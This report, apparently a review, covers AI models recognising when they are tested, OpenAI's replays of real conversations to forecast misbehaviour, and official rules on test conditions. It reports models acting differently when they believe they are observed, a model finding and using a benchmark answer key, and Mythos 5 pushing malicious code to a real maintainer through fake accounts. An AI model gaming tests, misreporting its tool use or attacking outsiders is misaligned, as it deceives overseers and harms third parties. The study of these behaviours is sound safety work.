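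Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways that are easy to confuse. They can ask a model whether a conversation comes from a test, which measures its ability to tell tests from real use. They can search its written reasoning for remarks that it is probably being tested. They can also check whether it acts differently when it believes it is being tested. A model that can recognise tests may never consider the question while it works, and one that notices a test may not change its behaviour. It may also act on its suspicion without writing it down. Only a change in behaviour makes a test result misleading, but this is harder to measure than the ability to recognise tests or written remarks about them.

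### Telling tests from real use

Needham and colleagues (2025) were the first to systematically measure how well AI models recognise tests, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the best of the nine models reached an area under the curve of 0.83 at telling test transcripts from real ones. The best figure for transcripts of agents carrying out tasks was 0.95.

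OpenAI has since measured much clearer test recognition in GPT-5.2. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's real ChatGPT conversations with its transcripts from ordinary tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as a test or real use. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone was overseeing or scoring it.

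| Measure | Real conversations | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classified the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Model stated that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% | None found |
| Model reasoned about oversight or scoring | 0.12% | 61.87–76.03% | 0.84% or more |

The detector's results correspond to an area under the curve of at least 0.97, but they may reflect the tests as much as the model, because the detector relied mainly on obvious features of format. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer real past conversations instead, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production.

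The detector also mistook some real conversations for tests, mostly when users were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. If only one in 1,000 conversations were a test, fewer than 2 percent of its flags would be correct. A model that behaved more safely only when it classified a conversation as a test would do so in about one in 19 real conversations, leaving users unprotected in the rest.

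Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts and found that the models recognised tests less reliably. The area under the curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The choice of transcripts probably explains some of the difference from OpenAI's result, because Li's real transcripts included many coding sessions, which can look like coding tests.

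The results also depend on how recognition is measured. Li and colleagues found that asking every model the same questions could understate the area by up to 0.08. In a separate experiment, which model had written the answers explained 11 percent of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed. Every judge found conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. A model can therefore appear better at recognising tests simply because the real conversations used for comparison were written in a different style.

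### What models write and what they do

GPT-5.2 stated that it was in an alignment test in about one in 5,600 real conversations and in at most about a quarter of actual alignment tests, although a detector identified nearly all of those tests. Searching a model's reasoning for such statements therefore gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test. Li and colleagues note that models without written reasoning mention tests in under 1 percent of cases, though there is no obvious sign that these models are unaware of being tested. How often a model mentions being tested can also change during training. Anthropic reported that this rate rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

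Anthropic has also looked in its models' internal activity for signs that they recognise tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company found such signs in about 26 percent of problems from a coding benchmark, 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive coding, and under 1 percent of real conversations whose users had agreed to the research. These signs are not evidence of changed behaviour, since a model could represent a task as a test and still do what it would have done anyway.

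The best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments that vary how much the model thinks about being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe such experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The models took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they introduced it. OpenAI and Apollo had also trained models not to scheme. This training reduced covert actions but made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from models behaving better when they thought they were being observed.

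Recognising a test can distort results in other ways too. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had inferred from the style of a question that it was probably taking BrowseComp, a test of web research. It found the answer key and used it, which inflated its score. A model that believes it is in a simulation might also behave worse than in real use, because it expects no consequences. An evaluator who knows only that a model recognised the test therefore can't tell whether the result is too favourable or too harsh.

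### The size of the gap

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose directly measuring the gap between behaviour in tests and in use, whether or not the model recognises the tests. Their evaluation differential is P_T − P_D, where P_T is the rate of some behaviour in test-like contexts and P_D is its rate on the same tasks in contexts like real use. If a model recognises every test but behaves the same way regardless, its differential is zero and test awareness is not a material condition for that behaviour.

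They also prove that a score averaged over test-like and realistic contexts can't reveal the differential between them. Suppose one model shows a behaviour in every test-like context and no realistic one, while another shows it half the time in both. With equal weighting, both models score 50 percent, but the first has a differential of 100 percentage points and the second has none. Running more tests would not help unless the evaluator scored the two kinds of context separately.

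How much it matters that a model recognises a test depends on what the developer wants to claim. If the model does something harmful in a test, that shows it can, whether or not it recognised the test. The test is weaker evidence of how often the model would do so in use, and a claim that the rate is below a safe limit can be wrong. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example in which a model schemes in 5 percent of test cases, below the developer's limit of 10 percent. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25 percent.

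The 20-point differential in this example is invented, and a developer would struggle to measure the real one. P_D refers to behaviour in use, which nobody has observed before release, so the evaluator has to estimate it from a simulation of real use. If the model recognises the simulation as a test, the measured differential could be close to zero however large the true one is.

### The UK replay of an attack on real people

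In July 2026, a model made the opposite mistake and treated real people as part of a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that the company's cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

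In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It called the people it was targeting "personas". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

If the model attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident. During long tasks, a model condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and reworded passages that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person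 with no connection to the exercise. Another model simulated the internet, so nothing the model did in the replay reached a real person.

The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its actions. When asked directly after about four of them, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack. This stopped most attacks, but the model still attacked in three of 25 runs, which they find concerning.

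The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, such as the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which is common among human developers. All the clearly invalid reasons the team found, in any model, supported that same conclusion. In an earlier investigation of other incidents, Anthropic likewise found that Claude tended to ignore or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet.

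Each replay began with an attack already under way, so these runs don't show how often Mythos 5 would start one. To measure that, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, the main reason in its reasoning when it stopped short, and how often it stated that its tool results were fake.

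| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping | Stated that tool results were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
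| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

The zeros for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 may mean different things. GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might have gone further in an easier exercise. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in about three quarters of its runs, so its rate might also have been higher if the runs had been longer.

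Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 percent of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time, and the newer models gave that answer much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the cause. An experiment that suppressed the newer models' reasoning about tests, like the one by OpenAI and Apollo, would help to settle the disagreement.

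### What the replay says about real use

Mythos 5 attacked real people in the original incident. Based on the replay, mistaking them for simulated people probably does not fully explain the attack. A developer should therefore not dismiss harmful behaviour in a test just because the model wrote that nothing was real. Models sometimes believe this outside tests too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that this happened in 0.76 percent of conversations in the company's internal use.

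The evidence is much weaker on how often Mythos 5 would do this for ordinary users. All the experiments were security exercises in which the task was to break into something, and the researchers had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The replays were also simulations. In the larger experiment, Mythos 5 rarely called its tool results fake and described online services as real more often than as simulated, which makes it less likely that awareness of being tested explains its attacks. GPT-6 Astra showed such high awareness that the team left it out of the main analysis of the incident.

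Good behaviour in such tests is harder to interpret. In a separate test, UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously sabotaged safety research. But every model it tested could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so the institute could not rule out that the models would behave differently outside the tests. UK AISI had earlier cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

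### Whether a safe test can stand in for a dangerous opportunity

Some AI safety researchers argue that making tests more realistic can't completely solve this problem. An evaluator who doesn't yet trust a model has to prevent it from doing serious damage during the test, but a useful deployment gives the model some power to affect the world, and so to do harm. Tests and deployment therefore always differ in this way, and a sufficiently capable model might detect the difference. Developers worried about deliberate deception care most about how a model acts when it could do serious harm.

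Williams and colleagues faced a practical version of this problem with coding agents, which edit files and send network requests. An unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm that the test was supposed to forecast, so they had a language model imitate the tools' responses, using information such as the original session and a copy of the code. Another model, given a real and an imitated session and asked to tell them apart, picked the imitation 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

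This supports the most practical reply to the argument, that a test only needs to be realistic enough to convince the model being tested. Today's models have limits, which evaluators can try to measure. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) also produced test transcripts that models could not reliably tell from real deployment data. But such results apply only to the models and scenarios tested, and GPT-6 Astra's 89 percent shows how easily a newer model can recognise a different simulation.

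Measuring whether a model can tell safe tests from dangerous deployments is also hard, because an evaluator needs examples of both, and collecting examples of dangerous deployments means taking the risk that the test was meant to avoid. Researchers can instead build a pretend deployment and check whether the model distinguishes it from a pretend test. If it can't, that is reassuring only if real deployments are no easier to tell from real tests, and researchers can't fully verify that in advance.

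The argument shows that a difference exists, but not that a model will notice it and act on it. Danger is also a matter of degree, so a developer can give a model slightly more access at each stage, watch it closely and compare its behaviour with that at the previous stage. This would catch a model whose behaviour worsens gradually, but not one that behaves well until the stakes are very high.

Giving models access to real systems makes tests more realistic but can harm outsiders, as several incidents in 2026 showed. According to Scientific American, Meta disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access, and that the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. UK AISI has since strengthened its monitoring and no longer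 enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. This protects outsiders but requires the institute to rely more on simulations that models may recognise.

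## Forecasting a model's behaviour by replaying real conversations

In deployment simulation, an unreleased model answers conversations that people have already had with a chatbot, which makes the test hard for the model to recognise. The developer counts how often the answers go wrong and uses the result to forecast how often they will go wrong after release. OpenAI now does this before releasing new models. Williams and colleagues at the company evaluated the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in these replays as in ordinary use. That removes one likely source of error, but only a comparison with real use after release can show whether the forecasts were right.

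### How a replay works

The procedure has five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message, discards the rest and removes identifying details.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
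4. OpenAI adds any new kind to the list and fixes a grader for each, meaning a language model with instructions for recognising that behaviour. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real replies, and OpenAI compares the results with the forecasts.

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a tax form, and OpenAI samples the third for replay. GPT-5.4 then sees all three questions and GPT-5.2's first two answers, and writes a new third answer. The user never sees this answer, so the replay can't show how they would have responded. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

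The study tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involve misleading the user, for example by inventing the results of a search.

The team made only its GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcomes. It calculated the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models were already in use. For GPT-5.4, it registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The revised forecasts could not have been adjusted to fit the outcomes, but they came too late to inform the release decision. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered", but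 only the March set existed before release.

### Which failures would become more common

Before release, a developer mainly wants to know whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the replays with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" test, which uses past conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. The test covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 predictions over three changes of model.

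| Size of the real change | Replay predicted the direction | Challenging prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times or more | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |

The replays outperformed the challenging prompts only on the larger changes, which matter most to a developer. But three of the six large changes that the challenging prompts missed concerned extremism. No model had produced any extremist content on those prompts, so they predicted no change each time, which the team counted as wrong. On the ten other large changes, the replays were right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times. The extremism result still shows a real weakness in the challenging prompts, because a test that every model passes perfectly can't predict an increase. The real rate of extremist content rose about fivefold between GPT-5.2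 and GPT-5.4, though it remained below 5 in 100,000 replies.

A replay also forecasts how often each behaviour will occur. The challenging prompts can't do this directly because OpenAI chose them for being difficult. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
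| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the strongest evidence for the method. The rate more than tripled, and the replay predicted this to within 5 percent. For emotional reliance, the replay predicted a slight fall, but the rate rose about two and a half times.

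Across all three forecast models, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same for rare and common behaviours.

### The guess that nothing would change

Failures that are common in one model tend to be common in the next, so a correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation between the forecasts and the real rates is about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast instead gives about 0.87. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

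Williams and colleagues had planned to test whether the replay could beat this guess that nothing would change. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. If a forecast gives a behaviour the rate p and the graders then find K cases in N replies, the penalty is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

The replay was closer than the guess for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the replay about two times in three (p = 0.66).

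This way of scoring gives most weight to common behaviours. The replay's forecast for false statements of fact was too low by a factor of 2.5, and raised its average penalty relative to the guess more than any other forecast did. Without that behaviour, the replay would have been ahead. OpenAI had initially entered GPT-5.2's rate for false statements as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the guess look worse. The replay had a small, statistically insignificant lead until the team corrected this and another error. Twenty behaviours are too few to establish that either method is better overall.

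The replay predicted rates in real use more accurately than the challenging prompts for six of nine kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). To make this comparison, the team used results from earlier models to convert each challenging-prompts score into an expected rate in real use. The team does not treat the result as confirmed, because it corrected a mistake in the challenging-prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, were not significantly more accurate than either alternative.

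OpenAI emphasises the behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, where the replay was closer than a guess of no change in eight of 11 cases. Where rates changed less, it was closer in only three of nine. Focusing on the larger changes favours the replay, because a guess of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5 times in those cases, and nobody knows before release which behaviours they will be. However, a developer can never get a warning from a guess of no change. OpenAI would have learned from the replay that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often.

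### Why the forecast for calculator hacking failed

"Calculator hacking" means that the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. The replay for GPT-5.4 predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, about 85 percent below GPT-5.2's level. The real rate was 35.2, more than triple GPT-5.2's level.

A forecast can be wrong because the replay software differs from the live product, or because people's conversations have changed since OpenAI collected the sample. To separate the two, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. If A is the rate of calculator hacking in that replay, the total error splits into two factors:

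35.2 / 1.7 = (35.2 / A) × (A / 1.7) ≈ 21.

The ratio 35.2 / A measures the error from the replay environment, because it compares the same model on the same kind of conversation, live and replayed. The ratio A / 1.7 measures the effect of switching from GPT-5.2's conversations to GPT-5.4's, because it compares two replays by the same model in the same environment.

Williams and colleagues found that, without error from the environment, their forecasts would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 at most for any behaviour. A was therefore at most about 4 in 100,000, and the environment accounts for a factor of at least eight. Even with perfect knowledge of what users would ask GPT-5.4, the replay would have missed most of the problem.

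The team suspects that environment errors arose mainly because it generated the replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch it has since fixed. Calculator hacking was probably especially sensitive to this mismatch because it depends on how the model uses its browser. For other behaviours, the two kinds of error sometimes partly cancelled each other out, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the replay was realistic.

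Changes in conversations matter less but are harder to eliminate. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's updates to the system prompt rather than from changes in what users asked. The team sampled conversations from a long period and now thinks using only the most recent ones would have been better.

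Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that an audit of replayed conversations can find new problems. When the team replayed GPT-5.1's release, the automated audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have discovered it before users encountered it. However, this was only one, fairly common behaviour, and the team ran the audit after the release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that none occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. They assume that the audit detects anything that appears ten times in the sample, but one success isn't enough to establish that.

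### Comparing one replay with another

OpenAI has since switched to comparing replays from two models. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, OpenAI had both GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol answer the same GPT-5.5 conversations. If seven out of eight cases of some behaviour don't show up in the replay environment for either model, both measured rates will be far too low, but the ratio between them will still be correct. The ratio will be wrong if the environment affects the two models differently, for instance because the new model uses its browser more.

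Before release, a developer can measure part of the environment error by having the current model replay its own conversations and comparing its behaviour in the replays with its recorded behaviour in real use. For GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misleading or otherwise unwanted behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but not several of those for misleading or otherwise unwanted behaviour.

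The GPT-5.6 replay predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40 percent, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies. It also predicted that bad responses on mental health would fall by about 40 percent and false claims to have finished a task by about 30 percent. OpenAI counted a change as significant if one that large would occur by chance less than 10 percent of the time. It did not correct for testing many behaviours at once, so about two in every 20 unchanged behaviours would appear to have changed significantly.

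OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the replay software so much that the real rates were no longer comparable with them. It could probably have avoided this by keeping the old graders and software until the check was done. It plans to make such checks possible for future models.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

A replay is much harder for a coding agent than for a chatbot, because one task can involve hundreds of actions that read or change files and online services. The files may also have changed since, so the language model that simulates the live systems needs information about how the files looked at the time.

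Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the imitating model four aids:

- the original session, so that it could repeat the real response to an identical command, including any failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of tool responses from other sessions
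- access to online services that let it read but not change anything

A second model was asked to tell real endings from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all four. Each aid helped on its own. The original session is less useful when the new model takes a very different approach, which is also when a developer most needs an accurate forecast.

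A simulation can look real and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so the team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own coding sessions. The misbehaviour rates in the replays were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. The simulations for later models were somewhat easier to spot. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated ending passed as real 42 percent of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol itself and 42.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

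The coding replay predicted an increase in severe misbehaviour from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI defines severe misbehaviour as actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of employees' use of GPT-5.6 Sol found an increase of similar size. This supports the method, but the replay was not purely a forecast from an older model's use, because some of the replayed sessions came from employees using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

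OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on the same 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. Less serious flags fell from 19.46 percent of tasks for Sol to 13.62 percent for Astra, although Astra searched for login credentials more often.

The fall in severe flags may overstate the improvement, because the monitor relies partly on a model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Astra also mentioned being tested in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original sessions, which came from several models. Test awareness does not seem to explain the result, because Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags on tasks where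 neither model mentioned a test.

These figures also apply only to ordinary coding work. Astra misbehaved severely in 0.063 percent of the replayed tasks. OpenAI also reports simulated security exercises in which the UK AI Security Institute did not tell Astra whether internet access was allowed. In those exercises, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent). It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Both results can be true because employees rarely give a coding agent a task like those exercises.

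### What the sample and the graders miss

The 1.3 million conversations did not represent everyone who uses OpenAI's models. The company left out users who had not let it use their data to improve models, temporary chats, business accounts, software that other companies had built on its models and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. People may well choose a temporary chat for their most sensitive questions, and someone who uploads a medical report or a contract may rely heavily on the answer. OpenAI excluded the same kinds of conversation from the forecast and the check, so the GPT-5.4 comparison can't reveal errors in those areas.

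Using the same graders before and after release creates a similar blind spot. If a grader misses half the cases of some behaviour, it will miss about half in both the replay and real use, so the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but it acknowledges that the one for false statements of fact is less precise. Several graders also need the model's reasoning to tell a lie from a mistake, so they would become less reliable if future models reasoned less openly.

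A developer who replays realistic conversations still has to decide what counts as a bad answer. The 20 behaviours include two related to sycophancy, reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional reliance, but not sycophancy itself. A replay of the April 2025 update would have contained plenty of flattery, but OpenAI would have had to write a grader for it or rely on the audit to notice it.

Past conversations can't contain requests that only a new model makes possible. If a chatbot gains the ability to manage a user's bank account, nobody will have asked its predecessor to move money. Williams and colleagues caution that good results across the GPT-5 series, whose models are fairly similar, do not show that the method would work after such a large change in capability. Replays also can't reliably find very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything that happens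 less than once in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use adversarial tests for rare but serious harms.

### Replaying public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't repeat the study, because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tested a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the anonymised transcripts.

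The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the team used recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour were right 63.9 percent of the time. This is better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, but an outsider who relied on these predictions to compare two models would often be wrong.

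*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. Predicted and real rates correlated at 0.65, and 95 percent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The predictions are accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to detect a doubling in a failure's rate.

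The errors were far larger for the six behaviours, such as falsely claiming to have completed work, that were most closely tied to tool use or longer tasks. WildChat contains little such use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted only of a greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as it had in real use, although the 2023 and 2024 conversations contained no examples of it.

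Outside researchers usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the graders, the average error for misleading and similar behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty rose much more than the error for other behaviours. It roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the reasoning expressed doubt.

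Public conversations also make it possible to compare models from different companies, which can't share their users' private chats with each other. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat messages and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

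Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the two tests, but don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failures such as made-up facts. Newer models also tended to do better on both tests, which may account for some of the agreement.

An OpenAI model judging OpenAI's products might favour them. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than others, because its conversations were with earlier versions of ChatGPT. Other companies could test this by comparing WildChat forecasts with their own private records, and Williams and colleagues have encouraged them to do so.

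## What laws and official guidance ask of test conditions

Official texts mostly let whoever runs a test decide how closely it should resemble real use, as OpenAI did with its replays. The Rite Aid settlement would require one company to have solid proof of accuracy before it used biometric security again, but general rules have to cover hospitals, police forces and chatbots with the same brief wording. Terms such as "similar" and "appropriate" can be read strictly or loosely.

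### Who has to test, and from when

The best-known US text, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), is voluntary. It lists outcomes for organisations that want to manage AI risks. One outcome, Measure 2.3, is that an organisation measures a system's performance and demonstrates it "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". The framework is for anyone who develops, buys or uses AI, and NIST explicitly does not intend it as a checklist. NIST is now revising it, so the wording may change.

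Federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI before deployment under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a binding memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to things like credit and public services. A system still counts as high-impact if a human checks each decision. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document their compliance, and they must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. The testing requirement does not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive it if testing would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

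The accuracy and robustness rules in *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act are for providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name, but they do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published in July, amended the Act and postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines before the duties began.

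Two non-binding guidance documents from July 2026 are addressed to evaluators. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) covers whole applications, including the tools and filters built around a model. *Best Practice*, which Singapore AISI hosts, covers automated tests of language models. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU.

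### How closely a test has to match

The table compares the five texts.

| Text | Who tests | When | Required closeness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Any organisation that chooses to | Before deployment and regularly afterwards | "Similar" to the deployment setting | Documented measures and known limits |
| Vought | Federal agencies with high-impact AI | Before deployment, then monitoring | "Reflect expected real-world outcomes" | Impact assessment, independent review inside the agency, signature accepting the risk |
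| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI | Before sale or use, once the rules apply | Suited to the intended purpose | Declared accuracy levels and metrics |
| Singapore AISI | Evaluators, voluntarily | Before deployment | "Reflect real production conditions" | Results by type of case, logs, thresholds |
| International Network | Outside evaluators, voluntarily | No fixed time | "As far as is practical" | Test protocol, full logs, margins of error |

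US federal wording used to be stricter. OMB's 2024 memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Vought's replaced, said that test conditions should "mirror as closely as possible" those of deployment. Agencies were not supposed to use an AI unless the results showed that it would achieve its benefits with its risks sufficiently reduced.

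The 2025 memorandum calls for pre-deployment tests and risk-reduction plans "that reflect expected real-world outcomes". It is unclear whether the tests must reflect those outcomes or only the plans must. Either way, the requirement now concerns outcomes rather than test conditions, so an agency could comply with an unrealistic test that happened to forecast field behaviour well. That is reasonable in principle, since the agency needs an accurate forecast, but it can't check the forecast until the system is in use.

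The memorandum also exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Where possible, people must be able to choose whether to take part, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices "where practicable". A pilot with real users is often the most realistic test available, so it makes sense to keep pilots easy to run. But none of these conditions specifically requires the agency to count errors, which Rite Aid failed to do in its own pilot.

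The memorandum's definition of "significant modification" is stricter. It includes a change in the context of use that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. This comes close to defining a material condition, but it covers changes to a system or its use, not differences between the first test and the first deployment.

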